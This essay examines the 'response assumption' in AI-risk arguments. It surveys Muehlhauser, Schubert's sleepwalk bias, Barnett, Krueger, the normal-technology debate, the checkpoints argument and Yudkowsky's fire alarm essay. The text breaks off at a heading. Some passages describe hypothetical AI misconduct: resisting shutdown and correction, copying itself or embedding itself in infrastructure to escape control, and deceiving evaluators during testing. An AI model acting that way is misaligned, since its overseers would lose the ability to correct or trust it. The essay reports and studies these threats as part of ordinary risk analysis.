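# Does humanity respond wisely to danger? Trust in human judgement as a premise in arguments about AI risk

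## What the disagreement is about

Much of the argument about AI risk is about how capable AI systems will become and whether anyone can control them. But every estimate of the risk also includes a guess about how quickly and how well governments, companies and the public will notice any danger and act on it. This guess is the response assumption. Writers often leave it unstated, and two people who agree on every technical point can still reach very different estimates because one expects a competent response and the other expects hardly any response.

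Researchers worry most about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI might cause human extinction. People might misuse it or have an accident with it, for instance by designing a pathogen deadlier than any natural one. Or an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human survival. The argument for the second is that nobody can yet specify exactly what they want an AI to do, and that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because it needs both to reach the goal. If such a system could also improve itself quickly, it might surpass human ability before its makers found their mistake, and then block their attempts to fix it.

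Experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. More than 100 AI specialists with a range of perspectives contributed to the report itself, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues.

### Muehlhauser's question

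In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with smarter-than-human AI, asked readers of the forum LessWrong whether the world's elites would "navigate the creation of AI just fine". He used "elites" to mean top decision-makers, such as government and corporate leaders, and "just fine" to mean without the special efforts that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, thought necessary.

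He had several reasons to worry. Otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and many people who had once expected AI soon had not taken safety very seriously. Elites had handled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War badly. AI might also arrive suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

Against this he set an argument for hope. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, and said that he did not endorse it himself. It has three premises:

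1. If visible signals precede advanced AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals will probably precede it.
3. If elites take safety measures, they will navigate the creation of AI just fine.

Muehlhauser supported the first premise by pointing out that the world had taken effective measures against asteroids and was spending heavily on climate change. He added that selfishness might even help, since an AI disaster would harm the powerful along with everyone else. For the second premise, he cited the mostly smooth progress of computer vision, speech recognition and game-playing programs. For the third, he argued that leaders can find good experts by crude methods, such as looking for Nobel prizes, and can use early AI systems to work on the safety problem.

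None of this comforted him much, and he replied to each premise in turn. He argued that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, put the chance that no visible signals would come at more than 10%, and expected the safety measures to be insufficient. He gave no other number, and unless he thought the chance was far higher than 10%, most of his pessimism must have come from his doubts about people. In a follow-up that June, *Elites and AI* (2013), he answered the question "probably not".

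Climate change is on both of his lists, as a failure of the elites among his reasons for worry and as a sign of their willingness to spend among his reasons for hope. Both descriptions are fair, because people have responded to climate change but, many would say, not enough. Any tally of humanity's successes therefore depends a good deal on whether the person counting includes every response or only sufficient ones.

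The phrase "without special efforts" is also somewhat ambiguous, because the people who worry about AI are part of humanity. A forecast of how humanity will respond has to include their work, but Muehlhauser deliberately left it out of his question because he wanted to know how much difference it would make.

### Three questions that people run together

Muehlhauser asked how well people will respond. That question is easy to confuse with how well forecasters predict the response, or with what role the prediction plays in an argument about AI. Answering one of these questions may not settle the others, as a hypothetical case shows.

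A person can think humanity is mediocre at handling danger and still think that forecasters rate it too low. For example, a hundred towns might each sit below a dam that will fail unless somebody repairs it. If engineers predict that only twenty towns will get the repair done, and fifty do, then the engineers were too pessimistic, even though the towns performed badly, since half of them flooded.

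Whether the engineers' gloom led them to overstate the risk depends on what they said. An engineer who tells a town "this dam will fail unless you repair it" isn't predicting whether the townspeople will act, so there is nothing to correct. But an engineer who announces an 80% chance of a flood has included a guess about that, and should have said 50%. The correction removes more than a third of the risk, though the town still has an even chance of being flooded. Statements about AI come in both forms, sometimes from the same person, and it can be hard to tell whether a high risk estimate already includes the chance that people will act to reduce the risk.

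The evidence differs too. Past dangers are evidence of how well people respond. Checking how well people predict that response means comparing forecasts with what happened, which is harder because few people write down in advance how they expect others to behave. Forecasting tournaments help a little. They have identified superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on events near enough for the forecasts to be scored. A superforecaster's opinion on whether the world will cope with advanced AI is worth hearing, but nobody has tested this skill on anything much like that question.

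### Judgement and action

Collective rationality is how well a group forms accurate beliefs and acts on them together, which is distinct from how rational its members are. It involves both judgement (noticing a danger and correctly estimating its size) and action (coordinating on a remedy). A group can be good at one and very bad at the other.

Noticing a danger is not enough for a group to respond well to it. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). Officials had identified the right general danger but misjudged how it would behave. When COVID-19 came, their preparations had not allowed for people without symptoms spreading it.

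Sound judgement can also be ineffective if the parties cannot agree on when to act. They may accept that AI could become dangerous but disagree about where the threshold for danger lies, or whether a given system has crossed it. *Capability-Based Planning* notes that AI developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a system has crossed one. The parties may also face a collective action problem, in which each does best for itself by acting in a way that leaves them all worse off.

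The 2008 financial crisis seems to have involved both kinds of failure. Senior officials ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, which was bad judgement. Other risks were no agency's responsibility, so everyone could leave them to somebody else. The researcher Jonah Sinick examined the crisis after MIRI asked him to look for historical cases that resembled the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth. MIRI published a summary of his work as *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013). Sinick thought the episode a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will handle AI successfully. "Small" seems right, since he called his investigation shallow and drew his impressions from a single book.

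The distinction helps in assessing a common reply to AI-risk arguments, that people will have many chances to stop. They can decline to build a dangerous system, keep it away from weapons, or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. They think most of the checkpoints come too late, because a system far more capable than its makers would have prepared for attempts to turn it off. They find the decision not to build it more promising, but that requires people to recognise the danger beforehand and then cooperate so that nobody else builds it either. *People will try to make ASI*, an essay in dialogue form about artificial superintelligence, likewise separates the claim that the danger will become obvious years ahead from the claim that people will then stop. Its pessimistic speaker rejects both, so persuading her of the first would not be enough to reassure her.

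Whether humanity responds adequately to AI risk depends partly on whether it responds in time. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments may conclude that AI needs restraining only after they have lost the ability to restrain it. By then, powerful hardware may have spread too widely, algorithms may have improved too far, or somebody may have released a catastrophically dangerous model. He adds that it may be impossible to know when that point will come. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that if AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply, societies will have much less time to adapt, so governments should write their emergency plans beforehand.

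### Neglect and overreaction

Groups can do too little about a danger or act too late, but they can also do too much or do something drastic about the wrong thing. The same society can make both kinds of mistake, as the steel town of Johnstown, Pennsylvania, did, though people sometimes talk as if a society must be prone to either complacency or hysteria.

In 1880 Daniel Morrell, the head of the ironworks in Johnstown, sent his chief engineer to inspect a neglected earthen dam fourteen miles upstream, which belonged to a fishing club for rich Pittsburgh families. The engineer found a large leak and no pipes for lowering the water. The club replied that Morrell's people were in no danger. Morrell offered to help pay for repairs, but the club declined and the matter dropped. McCullough's *Johnstown*, an article from the 1960s that American Heritage reprinted in 2025, describes a town that had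 heard talk of the dam breaking in one flood year after another and had grown tired of it. A few hours before the dam broke, a leading citizen was asked how much higher the water would rise if it did, and he said about two feet.

On 31 May 1889 at least three warnings went out from the village below the dam, according to the National Park Service's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the last probably reached Johnstown at about 3 p.m. The dam failed about ten minutes later. The official death toll was 2,209.

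Forty-seven years later, in March 1936, the rivers rose again and stood 17 feet deep at City Hall. The flood killed 25 people, according to TribLIVE's *Johnstown's 1936 flood killed 25, brought federal response*. The following afternoon, after the water had left the streets, a false rumour spread that the Quemahoning dam had burst. Engineers had built that dam after 1889, partly to reduce flooding. Sirens went off, and radio stations reported that the water was entering the city. Robert Boyle, a foundry worker whose diary is among the Johnstown Area Heritage Association's *1936 Flood Accounts*, estimated that thousands of people left his end of town in about twenty-five minutes. They waited on high ground for about two hours until they heard on the radio that the rumour was false. Another resident wrote that several people had died of shock.

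Fleeing was an overreaction to the actual danger, since there was none, but given what people had heard, a twenty-minute walk uphill was little effort to avoid drowning. Boyle recalled most of those on foot as calm, though he thought the drivers reckless. The people of 1889 deserve the same allowance, up to a point, because their dam had held every spring and the talk of it breaking had been wrong every time. The club is harder to excuse, because it had an engineer's report and an offer of money. A verdict on a group's response therefore needs to state whether it judges people by how things turned out or by what they could have known. People arguing about humanity's record often switch between the two standards without saying so.

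Johnstown also had a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act against a larger danger. In July 1862 part of the old dam washed out. Because the lake was low, the escaping water did little damage, and the owners let the dam decay for the next seventeen years.

Much of the debate about AI is over whether warning shots will come and whether they will lead to action. Many researchers expect strict and costly safety measures to become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near-misses, according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that an incident probably wouldn't slow a race to AGI. In its mathematical model, each competitor decides whether to rush by comparing the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. A disaster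 would harm the leader and the follower equally, so it lowers both payoffs by the same amount and doesn't affect the decision. An accident could therefore convince every competitor that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, and they would still race. It would help only if it were bad enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by holding developers liable for harm. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. Competitors who expected to share the gains would have more reason to slow down.

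### The positions

People who disagree about the response to AI tend to hold one of the views in the table below, though a person can hold more than one. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, holds two. He rejects what he calls the assumption of an inattentive humanity, the premise that society will ignore AI risk until it is too late, and worries more about hasty and poorly designed regulation. A person can also expect neglect first and panic afterwards. In an opinion that Muehlhauser collected in *Elites and AI*, the cryptographer Wei Dai imagined elites scrambling at the last minute to slow AI down, probably too late to matter.

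| Position | What its holders believe about people | What they conclude about AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Response underestimated | People do more to avoid a foreseen disaster than forecasters allow for, an error that Stefan Schubert named sleepwalk bias | Estimates that already include a gloomy guess about people are too high, though the risk may still be serious |
| Neglect expected | People will miss the danger, play it down, or see it and fail to coordinate in time | Estimates that count on a timely rescue are too low |
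| Overreaction expected | People will act, but out of fear or on a mistaken picture of the danger | Hasty measures may cost a great deal and leave the main risk where it was |

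## The view that humanity's ability to respond is underestimated

People who think forecasters underestimate humanity's response to AI usually accept that AI could be very dangerous. They object to one part of the risk estimates, the assumption about how well humanity will respond.

### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), a short forum post, the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how much others will do to avoid them. His examples were Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do nothing effective to avert a bloody revolution, and forecasts of environmental ruin, resource shortages and disaster from the Y2K computer bug. He thought that in most or all of these cases, a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked hard and cleverly to prevent it.

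Schubert suggested two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. He returned to this in a 2022 comment on the forum post *General equilibrium thinking*, contrasting planners who assume that the effort going into a problem will stay roughly the same with planners who expect other people to adjust. If two hundred researchers work on a danger today, asking whether two hundred will be enough in twenty years assumes that nobody will join them, however alarming the danger becomes.

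The other cause is that people confuse predictions with warnings, which say what will happen if nobody acts. An engineer gives a warning, for example, when she says that a dam will fail unless the town repairs it. Speakers switch between the two, and a warning sounds too gloomy when listeners take it for a prediction. Schubert added that the confusion may be useful. People know that somebody will do something about a serious danger, so a warning that disaster will follow if nobody acts alarms hardly anyone. A flat prediction of disaster is more alarming, which may be why people make such predictions.

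Schubert's examples are only illustrations, and one reader answered with a list of disasters that people did walk into. For example, diplomats had more than a month to settle the crisis that led to the First World War, and the crew of the Titanic had two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Schubert replied that it was unclear whether the reader was listing disasters or wrong forecasts. His claim was that people sleepwalk into disaster less often than others expect, so the list would count against it only if observers at the time had expected a better response. Another reader pointed out that settling the question would require a representative sample of past predictions, which is hard to assemble.

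Schubert didn't claim that the bias makes anyone safe. He called it one consideration among several, and allowed that people who study existential risk might have overcome it, or even overcorrected. He also thought it would be dangerous to work less on these risks because of it. In April 2016, prompted by the comments, he added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
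- Nobody is sure that it is coming, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it.
- People can see it, but it doesn't seem pressing enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns.
- The parties are in conflict, or each is tempted to leave the work to the others.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

This list may be the most useful part of the post, and it doesn't obviously favour optimism about AI. A pessimist could argue that every item applies to AI, citing rapid self-improvement, disagreement among experts, voters with other worries, rivalry between companies and countries, and the unsolved problem of specifying what an AI should want. Schubert named AGI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. He guessed that people don't distinguish enough between situations where sleepwalking is plausible and those where it isn't.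 If so, they expect too much sleepwalking in easy cases and too little in hard ones, and a general bias towards gloom is little evidence about AI until somebody works out which kind of case AI is.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A self-defeating prediction is a forecast that becomes less likely to come true because people act on it. Suppose, for example, that AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe without an adequate response and no chance with one. Suppose also that the chance of an adequate response is 20% plus the risk that an influential forecaster publishes. If the published risk is q, the chance that there is no adequate response is 0.8 − q, so the actual risk is 0.4(0.8 − q).

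| Published forecast | Chance of an adequate response | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 32% |
| 10% | 30% | 28% |
| 23% | 43% | 23% |
| 32% | 52% | 19% |
| 40% | 60% | 16% |

A forecaster who assumes that nobody will respond publishes 40%, which is pure sleepwalk bias. One who allows for the 20% but forgets that people will read the forecast publishes 32%. Both numbers are too high once people react to them. An accurate forecast q must still be right after publication, so q = 0.4(0.8 − q). This gives 1.4q = 0.32, and q is about 0.23.

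The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* calls this situation a paradox, because making a forecast changes the risk being forecast. A reader of the essay pointed out that there is usually no paradox. As long as the risk changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be accurate after people respond to it. There may be no such forecast if people's response changes abruptly at some threshold. For example, governments might have a 90% chance of responding adequately to any forecast of 25% or more, but only a 20% chance if the forecast is lower. If a forecast of 25% or more then led to a risk of 4%, and a lower forecast to a risk of 32%, no forecast would be accurate.

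The table also shows why Schubert worried about optimism. If a forecaster announces that there is no risk, the actual risk stays at 32%, the highest figure in the table. A forecaster who cares more about survival than accuracy also has a reason to exaggerate, since publishing 40% reduces the risk more than publishing 23%. Exaggeration presumably stops working once readers start to discount the forecasts.

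The essay recommends conditional forecasts as the remedy. A forecast such as "40% if nobody responds adequately, close to zero if somebody does" remains correct however many people read it, and readers can see from it how much their response matters. The essay suggests that some of the huge disagreement about AI risk comes from unstated assumptions about how people will respond. This seems plausible, though the essay doesn't estimate how much of the disagreement they explain.

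The feedback from forecasts is easy to overstate. If each percentage point in the forecast raised the chance of a response by only a tenth of a point, the consistent forecast would be 31%, compared with 32% for a forecaster who ignored the effect. Few people who publish an estimate of AI risk can expect to influence governments more than that. For most of them, overlooking how people will respond to the danger itself would be a bigger mistake than ignoring the effect of their forecast.

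### Barnett's case that people will pay attention

Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay applied Schubert's idea to AI in detail. Barnett thought the assumption that humanity would be inattentive had made some sense in older stories about AI, in which a small team in a basement made a discovery and its system went from harmless to dominant within weeks or hours. In those stories, nobody would regulate the danger because nobody could see it until the last moment. But by 2023 large companies were selling AI to the public, and governments had begun to discuss its dangers while it was still doing little harm. Schubert had objected on similar grounds when the researcher Marius Hobbhahn imagined the public forgetting serious AI incidents as quickly as it forgets oil spills.

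Barnett gave three reasons to expect governments to deal with even the harder parts of the problem. People think ahead and often, though not always, take advice from well-informed experts. AI's abilities will grow continuously and noticeably over years, so researchers will have time to study real failures and demonstrate them. And people naturally care about not being killed by AI.

This view depends largely on the claim that AI capabilities will grow gradually and noticeably. Experts can persuade a government more easily if they can point to failures, and people's wish to survive doesn't help until they know they are in danger. If a company kept its most capable systems internal, or if those systems improved a great deal in a few months, experts would have less evidence to show and less time to show it. Experts might also give conflicting advice, as they have so far.

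One difficulty is that an AI might be deceptive, behaving well during testing and differently afterwards. Barnett estimated a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting such deception in the most powerful models. The rules might require developers to test a model in a realistic simulation, question it after altering its internal workings, or have a separate "lie detector" model assess its answers. He didn't claim that any of these methods would reliably catch a deceptive system, so the danger could remain even if his forecast came true. However, he expected regulators to adapt if evidence showed that deception was harder to catch than they had thought.

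Barnett feared hasty regulation, and he gave the Digital Millennium Copyright Act as an example of how it could go wrong. The US Congress passed the act in 1998 to stop people copying films and music illegally. It banned breaking digital locks even where the copying was lawful, and some critics think it discouraged research on cryptography and so made computers less secure. Barnett concluded that people concerned about AI should focus on making regulation good, since substantial regulation would probably come anyway.

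That advice could be self-defeating in the way Schubert described, because some of the expected regulation may depend on the people campaigning for it. Barnett said that nobody should relax, but acting on his forecast is still safest if most of the pressure for regulation comes from people who won't read it.

### Krueger's argument from self-preservation

Barnett expected regulation to tighten as the public saw more of AI. David Krueger thinks leaders could act sooner, even without a disaster. Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a non-profit that Common Dreams describes as educating the public about AI's risks. In *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026), Krueger disputes the common belief that governments will do nothing until a rogue AI has killed many people.

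Krueger thinks this belief rests on the wrong comparisons. Politicians mostly had little personal reason to act before disasters like Chernobyl or the attacks of 11 September 2001, because their own lives were not clearly at stake. But a single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, and there may be no smaller incident first. A leader who understood this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. Krueger adds that concern about AI has been spreading for more than fifteen years, and very quickly since the start of 2026, and that job losses could turn the public against AI even if it stayed under control.

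Krueger's closest precedent is nuclear weapons. Governments seem to have understood how destructive these would be before anyone had detonated one, which is good evidence that leaders can take a danger seriously on expert advice alone. But they then built the bomb, and after the war, as Krueger says, the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete disarmament but could not agree on the details. The precedent therefore supports his view that leaders can recognise a danger, but it is evidence against their ability to coordinate a response. Fear for their own lives may not help them coordinate much, since a leader who is afraid of AI may be just as afraid of a rival getting it first.

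*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* takes the opposing view that institutions tend to respond to shocks, and not to forecasts alone. Americans knew about Soviet scientific advances before the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, but stayed complacent until the launch. By 1959 the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American research, had tripled. Sputnik killed nobody, and Krueger says that less harmful incidents can help by drawing attention to the danger, so the example is less of a problem for him than it may appear. The disagreement is over whether argument can prompt a response without any incident, and Krueger's claim depends on politicians first realising that their lives are at risk.

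Krueger is not optimistic about AI overall. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Because this estimate is conditional, it is compatible with believing that governments can change course.

### Whether slow adoption gives institutions time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have more faith in ordinary institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use the products well, each of which takes time. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating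 station, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's harms, like its benefits, come from using it rather than inventing it, so society can find and fix problems as AI spreads.

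Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar answer to the fear that competition will make companies reckless. Competing steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners neglected safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo took fewer risks than Cruise and Uber and did better. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out worse, because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and accept that regulation might fail if people adopted AI too quickly for regulators to step in.

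The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's development, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, however cautious hospitals may be. It gave the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an untested update. Grok's developer briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The reply also cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement.

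Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a tool can be available without people relying on it. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but for some this meant transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These surveys are now old and measured different things, so they don't settle how fast medicine is adopting AI.

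The argument probably depends less on medicine than on the adopters who matter most to the AI Futures Project, which are the AI companies, followed by governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using their own products. If they use AI to speed up AI research, they could build a dangerous system while the rest of the economy is still learning to use an older one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI cannot overcome obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps build a better one. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by the two camps, reports the same division. The AI Futures Project's side expects progress to accelerate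 rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects like those of earlier technologies.

The two sides also disagree about how much evidence to wait for. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They want governments to build their general ability to cope with shocks and be ready to change course as they learn more. The AI Futures Project compares this disagreement to early March 2020, when some commentators thought a severe COVID-19 pandemic too uncertain to worry about and others extrapolated the growth in cases. It argues that waiting for certainty was the mistake then, and that with AI there may be only one chance.

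This objection seems right about the worst cases. Steamboat explosions killed passengers, but the rest of society survived and could write safety rules. Slow adoption lets people learn from each accident, which is a good reason to expect them to handle the harms of ordinary use. It protects much less against a system that is already dangerous inside the company that trained it, or against a first accident that leaves no survivors to learn from it.

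### Whether people will use their chances to stop

The checkpoints argument doesn't depend on how fast AI is adopted. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and his co-authors pointed out that even a superintelligent AI would at first depend on people for electricity and computer chips, so it would have a reason to keep them alive until machines ran the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn off the computers if an AI tried to exterminate them. By 2023 he was himself calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

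Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include the decision to build it, giving up control of the resources it needs, the arrival of a fully automated economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint people encounter, they have an opportunity to intervene.
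4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well at these points.

The conclusion is only that people can prevent a catastrophe. The club that owned the dam above Johnstown could have repaired it in any of several years before it failed. Concluding that the risk from AI is low also requires the response assumption, that people probably will intervene.

Having many checkpoints would greatly reduce the risk if they failed independently. If each of five checkpoints had an even chance of stopping a dangerous AI, the AI would get past all of them only about 3% of the time. But one failure, such as nobody recognising the danger at any stage, could disable all five. If there were a 30% chance of that, the AI would have at least a 30% chance of getting through, however many checkpoints there were.

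Swoboda and colleagues doubt recognition, one of the two hidden premises they identify, because new AI models have shown abilities that nobody predicted and developers understand little of how their systems work. Tools for looking inside a model can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. Leading researchers also disagree so widely about the risk that some of them must be badly mistaken. A law could make recognition less important by requiring companies to show that a system is safe before they build it, since doubt would then be a reason to stop. But legislators would need to take the general danger seriously to pass such a law.

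A defender of the argument might say that people will get practice at controlling AI. If AI improves gradually, some systems will try to evade control before they are capable enough to succeed, and people will catch them. Swoboda and colleagues' doubts about the later checkpoints mostly concern a system far beyond human ability, which could copy itself to other computers or embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. Those checkpoints would be much more useful if weaker systems failed visibly first and people responded by tightening control.

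The other unstated premise is that developers will cooperate. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and no leading company paused. Swoboda and colleagues infer that companies that would not pause then are unlikely to behave responsibly when much more money is at stake. Their failure to pause is good evidence against relying on voluntary restraint but weaker evidence against legal limits, because a company that pauses alone falls behind, whereas a law can also hold back its domestic rivals.

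Some people inside the companies seem to want that kind of help. Jack Clark's newsletter reports that roughly 1,300 employees signed a statement asking the United States to help them pace AI progress. The AI Futures Project has doubts about institutions, but according to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. The plan could succeed only if rival companies and governments kept to it for more than a decade, so the group presumably thinks such cooperation is possible, though it may not expect it.

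## The view that humanity will neglect the danger or act too late

Barnett and Krueger expect people to act once they recognise the danger. Pessimists doubt that people will recognise it in time, or that recognising it will be enough. Most of their arguments can apply even to sensible people who value their own lives. Such people can each wait for somebody else to act first, and a disaster that shocks everyone can still lead them to fix the wrong thing.

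### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), argued against the idea that people can safely leave work on AI risk until AGI is closer. He began with ordinary fire alarms, which he thought were useful because they create common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. He thought smoke coming from under a door was better evidence of a fire than an alarm, and he couldn't recall an alarm that had turned out to mean a real fire.

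He based this on a well-known experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latane and Darley (1968) had students complete a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. Some students were alone, some were in groups of three, and others sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke.

| Who was in the room | How often a student reported the smoke |
|---|---|
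| One student | 75% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

If the three students in a group had acted independently, each with a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, somebody would have reported it in about 98% of groups. According to a textbook from Central New Mexico Community College, students who were alone noticed the smoke in about five seconds, but in groups it took more than twenty seconds, on average, for anyone to notice it. After four minutes, only 12% of the groups had reported it.

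Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. Each student is uneasy but tries to look calm while checking on the others, so they all see only calm faces. But the students may instead have taken the others' calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless, which doesn't require embarrassment. The results fit both explanations. In the case of AI, people who are merely embarrassed need permission to act, but people who have concluded that there is no danger need to be persuaded that there is.

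Eight groups is a small sample, though Yudkowsky had read several replications and called the effect blatant. However, the podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings from several countries, which found that bystanders usually step in when a fight breaks out in public, and that somebody is more likely to help when more people are around. Groups may respond well to obvious emergencies, such as a fight, and badly to ambiguous ones, such as smoke that might be steam. If so, Yudkowsky's argument depends on whether the danger from AI will stay ambiguous.

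Yudkowsky thought that sceptics would have a reasonable case almost until the end. When a computer first does something impressive, this may show that AI has improved or that the task was easier than it looked, and the first impressive feats will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He thought that Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mostly showed that chess was easier than people had believed. He took AlphaGo's later success at the board game Go more seriously because its methods were more general, but he didn't think anyone could say how many years were left.

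Experts may fail to foresee even their own breakthroughs. In 1901, two years before their first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that such a flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he produced one three years later. Yudkowsky suspected that AI researchers were judging the distance to AGI by how hard their own work felt. That feeling won't change as AGI gets closer, because companies pay researchers to work on hard problems. At one conference, after most of a panel had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panelists for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, one of which was unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything.

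He also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. One group gave even odds that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Another group, asked about every *task* instead, gave even odds within 44 years. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers were guessing. Readers of the essay pointed out that the first group had already answered questions about particular occupations, and may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent. If so, the gap is less absurd, but the order of the questions could still move an expert forecast by decades.

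Yudkowsky predicted that sceptics would still be objecting shortly before AGI arrived, perhaps by saying that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and experts still disagree about how near the danger is, so his prediction has held up well.

He offered a test for anyone who feels too uncertain to act. Suppose you thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and everyone else on Earth agreed with you about that and about what to do. If you would then feel comfortable acting, your hesitation is about other people's opinions and not about AI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) promoted the essay with its warning that people who don't act despite the uncertainty will, on average, wait "until after it's essentially over".

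### Whether concern can grow without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher who had led that survey, wrote the main reply. She argued that fire alarms help people in several ways, such as by giving them evidence or an authority to follow, and that most of these can happen gradually. Each respected scientist who voices concern about AI makes it a little less embarrassing for the next to do so. People came to worry about climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons without a single moment when worrying became acceptable. Grace also suggested that people could create alarms deliberately, for example by having governments agree beforehand which test results would oblige them to act.

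One commenter on Grace's reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, agreed that natural fire alarms are rare but saw very little evidence that, without them, people coordinate well before a danger arrives. The commenter cited the international response to COVID-19 as a counterexample. The criticism seems fair. Grace's examples show that concern can build gradually, but a very concerned society can still act too late.

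Events in September 2026 support Grace on the narrower point. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. National news programmes interviewed Coxon, politicians called for regulation, and the heads of several leading AI companies backed a slowdown, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Nate Soares wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that AI researchers now widely accepted at least a 10% chance of human extinction if companies rushed to build superintelligence. Soares co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, so he had no reason to exaggerate how well the public debate was going.

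Yudkowsky had expected any general panic to be a coincidence and to focus on fairly trivial dangers. This panic was about extinction and started with people who build AI, so he was probably wrong that worrying in public would remain embarrassing until somebody had built AGI. His larger fear was that people would start too late, and a month of alarm is not enough to show whether he was right about that.

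### How sensible people produce bad outcomes

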